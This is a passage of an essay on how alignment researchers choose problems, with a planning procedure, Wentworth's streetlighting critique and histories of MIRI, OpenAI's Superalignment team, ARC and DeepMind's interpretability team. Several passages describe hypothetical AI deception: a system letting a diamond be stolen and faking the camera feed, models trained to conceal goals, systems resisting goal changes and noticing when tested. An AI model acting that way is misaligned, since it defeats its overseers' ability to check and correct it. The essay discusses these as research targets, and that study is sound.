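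The table overstates the study's value by assuming that the study's answer is always right and that the middle project's difficulty is unrelated to that of the whole problem. If both are hard for the same reason, switching to the middle project gains less. But the table also leaves out what other people could do with the answer. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* argues that clear evidence of an Apollo-sized problem would justify far more funding, and that evidence of something like P versus NP would make a pause the only rational course. For a small team, those effects could easily be worth more than a better choice of project.

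Experts haven't settled the question. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress. Greenblatt tells Transformer that methods for supervising stronger AI systems have worked better than he expected, but he expects many things to start breaking once models are far beyond human ability. A commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, disputes the view that people have learned little about the difficult parts, arguing that today's systems already show that intelligence needn't look like ruthless optimisation.

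A useful study would turn the arguments that alignment is extremely difficult into predictions about existing systems, or try to produce the feared failures in weaker models. Researchers could also solve the easy parts first and watch how quickly progress slows. That works if difficulty rises smoothly, but it gives no warning if the last part requires an idea nobody has had yet. They might also rely on so much human supervision for the easy parts that they learn nothing about systems people can't supervise.

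The most natural way to learn is to try an approach and see whether it fails, but a failure may mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies a solver who can spend effort thinking up new approaches. An approach may be sound or flawed, and even a sound one succeeds slowly if the problem is hard. In one example, each approach has a 75% chance of being sound, and the problem has a 50% chance of being hard. After a period of work on one approach without success, Bayes' rule puts the chance that it is sound at about 41% and the chance that the problem is hard at 60%. An equally long failure on a second approach raises the chance of a hard problem to 69%. It also raises the chance that the first approach was sound to about 43%, because the first failure is now more likely to be due to the problem's difficulty.

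A new idea also looks less attractive by then, since it would probably be slow to succeed. The best policy is therefore to divide effort between the two old approaches before starting a third. If the solver knew the difficulty from the start, abandoned approaches would never be worth returning to. Wu assumes that a breakthrough is obvious when it comes, which may not be true of alignment. Still, the result gives a team good reason to record why it dropped an approach, and to reconsider it if the next few also fail.

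### A blank version of the procedure

| Project | x | y | Chance a solution exists, s | Value, v | By-product, b | Past effort, z₀ | Serial years | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | | | | | | | | |
| Middle | | | | | | | | |
| Piece | | | | | | | | |

1. Define success for each project in one checkable sentence.
2. Fill in x as the least total effort that could plausibly be enough, and y as the most the project could need if it is possible at all. If the range is less than about tenfold, use the record of similar projects instead.
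3. Estimate s. Then set v by dividing the fall in risk from this project by the fall in risk from a complete solution.
4. Name the by-product of a failed attempt and the people who would use it. If there is nobody to name, set b to 0.
5. Choose a few dates and give them weights that add up to 1.
6. For each date, multiply people by years by the expected boost from AI labour to get the new effort, z. Use a separate boost for each project.
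7. Work out P for each date. With little past effort, P = ln(z/x)/ln(y/x). If z₀ is already above x and the problem is still unsolved, P = ln((z₀ + z)/z₀)/ln(y/z₀). Keep P between 0 and 1, and set it to 0 if the serial years don't fit.
8. For each date, calculate s × P × v + (1 − s × P) × b. Multiply by the date's weight and add up the results.
9. Change one input at a time until a different project wins, and write down the value at which it happens. Start with v, x and the weights.
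10. Take the input whose switching point is closest to the original guess. Work out what a short study of it would cost, subtract that time from every date, and run the calculation again for each answer the study might give.

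## How each choice has gone wrong and how to notice early

In 2024 Wentworth published a postmortem of alignment research, *The Field of AI Alignment*. He thought most researchers had settled on problems that are easy to work on, whether or not humanity's survival was likely to depend on them. He called this streetlighting, after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park and searches under a streetlight because he can see there. He mostly assumed this was true and tried to explain how it happened.

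### Why researchers might drift towards easy problems

Part of his explanation is selection. Suppose Alice and Bob are new researchers with similar training. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, comes to understand why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets some small results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. It is easy to see that Bob has results, but very hard to measure whether they help anyone survive.

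Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 80% of those on hard problems and 10% of those on easy ones give up. After two years, two people are still working on hard problems and about 40 on easy ones. The result would be the same if the easy problems were the right ones to work on, which Wentworth says is possible under this model. So the popularity of a research direction is weak evidence of its value.

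Companies may select among ideas in a similar way. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who wants to win the race to AGI and also needs a safety strategy. One expert tells him that alignment is far too hard for racing to make sense, and another holds views somewhat compatible with racing. He adopts the second expert's views, which are more convenient, and as they spread through the company, they become more favorable to racing than the expert's original views were.

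Selection doesn't explain why newcomers turn to easy problems before anybody has judged their work, so Wentworth adds a mechanism he calls "flinching away". Carol, another newcomer, is reading about eliciting latent knowledge when she notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody would notice failures, so nobody could fix them as they appeared. She briefly wonders whether people could manage without accurate sensors. Wentworth thinks this is the first time she has considered the real problem. But she sees no way to start on it and goes back to something easier within seconds.

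Carol justifies her choice afterwards. She might claim that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, hope that an easier version will still help a bit, or leave the hard part to future AI systems. Wentworth thinks that most often she never asks whether her work brings anyone closer to aligning a superintelligence, because the people around her treat the work as useful.

It is hard to show that another researcher is flinching. Carol's justifications are also the standard arguments for component work, and some of them may be right. Wentworth expects someone who is flinching to find a new justification whenever an old one fails, but a researcher with several good arguments would look much the same. The idea is more useful to researchers checking themselves, who can try to remember whether they compared the problems before changing direction or only afterwards.

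### What his critics replied

One commenter thought Alice, Wentworth's example of good judgement, might have given up too early. Theory can sometimes rule out a whole class of solutions, but nobody had done that for eliciting latent knowledge or debate. The commenter suspected that people often declare an approach hopeless at the first apparent obstacle.

Another commenter described the opposite danger, persevering with the wrong hard problem. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so most of them must be mistaken, and those who stick to their view may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. The commenter guessed that this had done about as much damage as streetlighting, and pointed to leading researchers' agendas from 2018 that had made little progress. This is a serious problem for Wentworth's diagnosis, because praising people for staying with hard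 problems doesn't help them choose the right one.

A third reply compared alignment with research on making AI more capable. Many language researchers once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that ignored the real problem of meaning. The networks were shallow in some ways but still turned out to be a large step forward. The commenter also estimated that at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine learning conference contribute nothing towards AGI. Capabilities research is still advancing alarmingly fast, so a field can succeed even when most of its work is useless.

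Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but complained that in alignment even the most popular work is poor, so newcomers copy the wrong things. The commenter answered that the most popular work in AI hadn't been the most important either. Many academics disliked GPT-2, and almost nobody noticed an early paper on how performance improves with scale.

Wentworth then proposed asking whether a result is general enough to still matter once people have solved the rest of the problem, since a solution will change several things in ways nobody can predict. By this test, he thought interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. He dismissed most work on model organisms, generalisation and scalable oversight as practically useless for aligning systems much smarter than people, but didn't go into detail in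 that exchange. Another commenter objected that critics like him keep repeating the same general worry and rarely engage with particular papers. In the commenter's experience, researchers who get detailed criticism are often willing to discuss how their work might fail, and even to change direction.

Participants agreed less about whether flinching is common. One sceptic pointed out that researchers win respect for presenting important new difficulties. Another participant replied that people used to admit openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to earn a living. Both were relying on personal impressions.

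Wentworth's account of recruitment held up less well. He blamed university clubs for bringing in ordinary science undergraduates, and wanted people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc. But a commenter with figures from MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, reported that only about 20% of participants in its last four or so rounds were undergraduates. Personal recommendations brought in more of its latest applicants than any other source, and student groups ranked much lower. MATS is only one programme, but Alice and Bob might have entered the field through it.

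### When "useful" turns into "enough"

A less obvious mistake for people who work on components is to overlook that a technique can be worth developing even though it couldn't align a very capable system. Interpretability, for example, can at best give the clearest explanation of a network that a person could understand. If the network relies on concepts too complicated or alien for any person to understand, that explanation will leave out something important, and no amount of engineering will fix that.

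There are still good reasons to do the work. The technique may be enough for a handover or become part of a better method. Networks may turn out to use convenient concepts, and a team may learn how to do the research that comes next.

Each of these is a reason to think the technique is *useful*. It is a mistake to conclude from them that it is *sufficient*, or to switch between the two claims depending on who is asking. Suppose a researcher tells a funder that a project matters because of superintelligence. When a critic points out that the method would fail on a superintelligence, the researcher replies that it was only meant for current models. Each answer could be defended on its own, but using both protects the project from any objection.

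Some people who seem to switch like this don't believe the method has such limits. It helps to ask them for two sentences, one about what the method would do if it worked perfectly and one about what else people would need. A commenter on Wentworth's postmortem noticed that researchers often quite easily give up the belief that their approach will solve alignment, but hold on to the belief that their own research is valuable.

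### MIRI's foundational research

MIRI has changed its approach several times. By MIRI's account, Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it focused on agent foundations and on giving the young field a good start.

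MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that senior staff had concluded short timelines were more likely than they had thought. MIRI then moved its main effort to research directions that involved much more engineering. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the part that excited him most was the search for practical new foundations for alignable AI that did not rely on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which developers train neural networks. This was whole-problem work in a strong sense, since it would have replaced the way the rest of the industry builds AI.

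The push lasted nearly four years. MIRI was disappointed with the early results, kept working on it, and became more pessimistic. The *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than expected and announced that MIRI was scaling the work back. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. He wasn't sure whether the execution was to blame.

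In 2020 MIRI scaled back the programme it had started in 2017. Its agent foundations team stayed the same size, though MIRI did not try to expand it. The foundational work had also produced things other people could use and criticise. MIRI's publications from this period included a decision theory paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which a philosophy journal accepted, and an argument for prioritising alignment methods that work without models of human beings.

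A MIRI employee, speaking personally, later said the agent foundations team had been a "slam dunk" at the time, because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. The same employee thought a research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. These are an insider's views, but the employee usefully distinguishes whether a bet was sensible from whether it produced results.

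MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans. In 2023 it made policy and public communication its main work, a change it announced in its 2024 strategy update. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons: MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful about international agreements to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. If politicians and the public had been less receptive, MIRI might have kept research as its top priority despite its pessimism.

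Not everyone at MIRI agreed. Lisa Thiergart wrote in a note to its strategy update that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that MIRI should do more technical work to support regulation, such as on safety standards. A commenter on the update thought MIRI had given up on theory too early. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed their own approach to the problem, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and progress looked impossible until someone dropped that assumption.

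Lack of money doesn't explain the change. According to MIRI (2024), its yearly spending between 2019 and 2023 ranged from $5.4 million to $7.7 million, and it expected to end 2024 with $16 million, enough for just over two years. Its first fundraiser since 2019 brought in about $3.4 million, including matched donations, towards a goal of $6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that further donations then helped to roughly triple its reserves. The money now supports different work. MIRI planned for its communications team to spend 2026 helping others raise the alarm about superintelligence, and the same announcement lists six new papers from its technical governance team.

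Organisational problems may have contributed. A researcher whom MIRI had once supported praised its work on agent foundations but thought it had been insular, badly organised and too proud to study earlier research properly. The researcher also thought MIRI's change of direction had hurt other theorists, because many people took its defeat as proof that the whole approach was doomed. In the comments on *What Just Happened?*, a retrospective on the field, a critic blamed MIRI for planning to build a friendly AI with a small team. Another commenter suspected the critic was overstating this.

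### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. This first target was much narrower than the whole problem, which the team planned to hand over to the automated researcher.

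Its best-known result came that December. To study how people might supervise systems smarter than themselves, the team used a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor. It trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of them wrong. With an adjustment that gave more weight to GPT-4's own confident answers, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on a set of language tasks. The method did less well at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer. The experiment was a good small version of a future problem, though a weak AI model may make different mistakes from a human supervisor.

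Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, about ten months into the four years. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike said publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for some time, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to products.

Leike's complaints are about the organisation, so we can't learn much from them about whether four years was realistic or whether automating alignment research would have worked. If the team had continued, its deadline would have been July 2027, which is still nine months away. But the episode shows that a plan can depend on something no experiment will test, in this case that a company would keep giving a large share of a scarce resource to work that brought in no revenue.

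### The Alignment Research Center's change of method

ARC began with the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which its 2021 report illustrated with a story. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The system might protect the diamond, or it might let a thief take it and put a picture of a diamond in front of the camera. The system has the information to tell which happened, and ARC asked how to train it to tell people.

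The report proposed one training strategy after another and, for each, described a situation in which it would fail. Early in 2022 ARC also paid outsiders $274,000 for ideas. None solved the problem, but the exercise met the standard Yudkowsky had asked for on Arbital, since anyone could refute a proposal in an afternoon by finding a case where the system would lie and still do well in training.

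ARC then moved to heuristic arguments, which explain why a mathematical fact is probably true but are less rigorous than proofs, so new information can overturn them. With such an explanation of why a neural network behaves well during training, people might notice when it later produced the same good-looking result for a different reason, as with the picture in front of the camera. ARC was therefore still working on the original problem, through a more basic piece of theory.

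An outside critic saw this as a move in the wrong direction. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* praises Christiano's earlier ideas but describes the new research as an attempt to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs". The critic expects alignment to come mainly from experiments, as progress in deep learning has. This view is less convincing for systems that people can't safely experiment on.

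Christiano left in 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government and is now returning to lead ARC. ARC has neither solved nor abandoned the problem it posed in 2021, so its history doesn't yet count as a failure or a success. A supporter could say ARC moved to heuristic arguments to work from a sounder basis, while a sceptic could say it was backing away from a problem that kept producing discouraging results. One way to decide is to check whether the theory has brought ARC closer to a method that handles the vault.

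### Google DeepMind's interpretability team

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent several years trying to reverse-engineer neural networks. One of its main tools was the sparse autoencoder, which breaks the activity inside a network into thousands or millions of features, in the hope that each will correspond to something a person can understand. In 2024 the team released a large collection of these autoencoders for Google's Gemma models so other researchers could use them.

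In March 2025 the team reported disappointing results from a test of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request missing from the training data. Detectors built on the autoencoders did worse than a simple linear probe, an obvious baseline that looks for a single direction in the network's activity. The team gave the autoencoders lower priority, though they could still be useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for.

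In December 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and his colleagues described a broader change, from ambitious reverse-engineering to pragmatic interpretability. They now start from a problem that matters for making AGI go well, choose the simplest method that might solve it, and measure progress on a task that stands in for the real goal. They changed mainly because reverse-engineering had made less progress than they had hoped, and because models now behave in ways worth studying directly, such as detecting when somebody is testing them.

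This is the clearest change of research choice among the four programmes, because the organisation kept the team and the team gave reasons based on its own results. But it happened less than a year ago, and nobody can yet tell whether it was right. Pragmatic methods will probably show quicker progress whether or not the change was right, because the team now chooses tasks on which it can measure progress. Wentworth would say that choosing tasks this way is how people end up working on easy problems instead of important ones. The team could answer that working on a stand-in task chosen for its connection to a real danger is better than pursuing a complete explanation and never reaching it.

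### What four cases can show

These histories make it tempting to say that whole-problem work fails. But most ambitious research would fail even if it were the right choice. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that whole-problem work is a sound bet. If it is sound, 90% of programmes still fail, and if it isn't, 97% do. After one failure, the chance that the bet is sound falls from 50% to

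0.9 / (0.9 + 0.97) ≈ 48%.

Four independent failures would lower it only to about 43%. The actual evidence is weaker because three of the four programmes had strong links to the same small community, one ended over priorities and resources, and one is still going. All four are also famous, and programmes that quietly ran out of money might look quite different.

Nobody has yet aligned a superintelligence with any method, so there is no successful programme to use as a comparison. It is just as easy to imagine component work failing, because a tool can pass every test and still do nothing about the danger. That failure might not become visible until it was too late to study it.

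The cases are more useful for finding questions to ask about particular projects. MIRI's history is a reason to ask, well before a project's fourth year, what concrete result would justify a fifth. The end of Superalignment is a reason to check what a project depends on that only other people can provide.

### Warning signs

A whole-problem project is in trouble if nobody could refute any of its claims within the next few months. Even a small claim is enough for this test. For example, a theory of what agents want might predict which of two simple training methods will produce a system that resists a change of goal. If the project claims only that the field is confused and that its theory will eventually remove the confusion, critics have nothing to test.

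A lack of publications is a weaker sign. Darwin and Einstein each went years without a publishable answer to their main question. But a commenter on Wentworth's postmortem noted that Darwin sent at least 7,591 letters and Einstein more than 14,500. Nobody in the thread knew how many were about science. Even so, people can work on an unfinished theory for a long time and still regularly expose it to criticism.

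Another bad sign is that nobody has worked through a single case from start to finish. A general definition of a goal should give sensible results for a thermostat, a chess program and a small trained network. If the theorist always finds a reason to improve the definition before applying it, the hard part may be the application they keep postponing. Trying a case and failing is more useful, because the failure usually shows which assumption was wrong.

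A team working on one component can check whether it can name who would use the result. Saying that the work "will help with oversight" isn't specific enough. A team building a test for deception, for example, should be able to say who would run it, on which model, and what that person would do differently after a bad result. A company that would release the model despite a bad result doesn't count as a user.

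Progress on only the easy part is harder to spot because it feels like success. Suppose a researcher thinks her method has a 30% chance of working on models that actively hide something. She can test it on models that hide nothing, where a method that will eventually work passes 95% of the time and one that will eventually fail passes 90% of the time. Or she can test it on models that another team has trained to conceal a goal, where those pass rates are 80% and 20%.

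| Test | Chance the method works, after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Models that hide nothing | 31% | 18% |
| Models trained to conceal a goal | 63% | 10% |

Passing the easy test raises her estimate by one percentage point, though it would still produce a nice graph and probably a paper. A researcher who has passed several such tests can ask how surprised she would have been to fail any of them. If she would have been very surprised, she has learned little about the hard part from passing.

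Short grants make this worse. One junior researcher in the thread thought almost all newcomers spend too long producing papers, and would have stopped sooner without grants that required visible progress. Another participant was trying to arrange one or two years of funding for some newcomers so they wouldn't have to plan around six-month grants. Longer funding gives Alice more time but also lets a mistaken project run longer, so it works best with agreed review points.

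### Writing down what would change one's mind

Conditions for stopping are easier to set before the work starts, when there are no results to defend. *My Central Alignment Priority (2 July 2023)* is a public example of a researcher doing this. The writer divides alignment into steering, which means getting an AI system to pursue a chosen goal at all, and choosing a goal that is good enough. The writer then considers what would happen if they worked on each part first and found good ideas, or bad ideas that seemed good. They conclude that they should work on choosing the goal first, partly because only one organisation seemed to be making a serious effort on it.

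It then lists events that had not happened and would change this conclusion:

- If somebody obviously solves one of the two problems, the writer will turn to the other.
- If a global pause really constrains the leading companies, the writer will tentatively favour steering, which seems harder and could use the extra time.
- If people find a way to enhance the abilities of alignment researchers, the writer will get enhanced and then reconsider everything.
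- If an important new fact comes up, the writer will redo the analysis.
- If other people report that the work is unhelpful or harmful, the writer will revise the plan or, in a serious case, stop doing technical alignment.

This list is good because nearly every event on it comes with an action, and one of the actions is to leave the field. The writer also explains how the favoured approach could end in disaster if somebody gives a powerful system a formal goal that looks right but turns out to be lethal.

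However, the list isn't a reliable way to catch a failing project. Most of the events on it happen outside the project, and none of them is "a year has passed and I have nothing". Someone could work on goals for a decade without triggering any of them, as long as nobody complained. The conditions also have no dates, and "obviously solved" leaves the judgement to the person with the most reason to avoid making it.

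A more demanding version would add a result, a date and an outside judge. For the test of deception, it might look like this:

| Result on 1 March, with ten models that another team has trained to conceal a goal | Action |
|---|---|
| The test identifies at least 8, and a simple baseline identifies 5 | Give it to the named user and start on harder models |
| It identifies 6 or 7 | Spend one more month finding out why it misses the others |
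| It identifies 5 or fewer | Stop, and publish the failure |

The other team should keep the answers secret until the test is complete. With only ten models, the result could land in one row rather than the next by chance, so a team that can test more models should do so.

A theorist can do the same with a worked case. She might commit to applying her definition to the thermostat, the chess program and the small network by 1 June, and ask a sceptical colleague to judge whether the answers follow from the definition or from her own intuition. If the definition fails, she can spend a month looking for the reason. If her last two attempts failed for the same reason, she should either study that obstacle directly or change projects.

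Review dates should depend on how quickly the work can produce evidence. Reviewing a theory every two weeks would push most people towards whatever they can finish in two weeks, and lead them to quit for the same reason Alice did. A review after four years comes too late for anyone who expects transformative AI in five. Between reviews, the researcher can stop asking whether the project is worthwhile, which helps because constant doubt makes it hard to think about a difficult problem.

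If the review goes badly, the researcher should write up what she tried and why it failed. Several people in the discussion of Wentworth's postmortem wanted more such write-ups, because other researchers mostly hear about successes and may unknowingly repeat failed attempts. A useful write-up distinguishes approaches that a counterexample ruled out from those she dropped for lack of time or money, so that the next person knows which are still worth trying.
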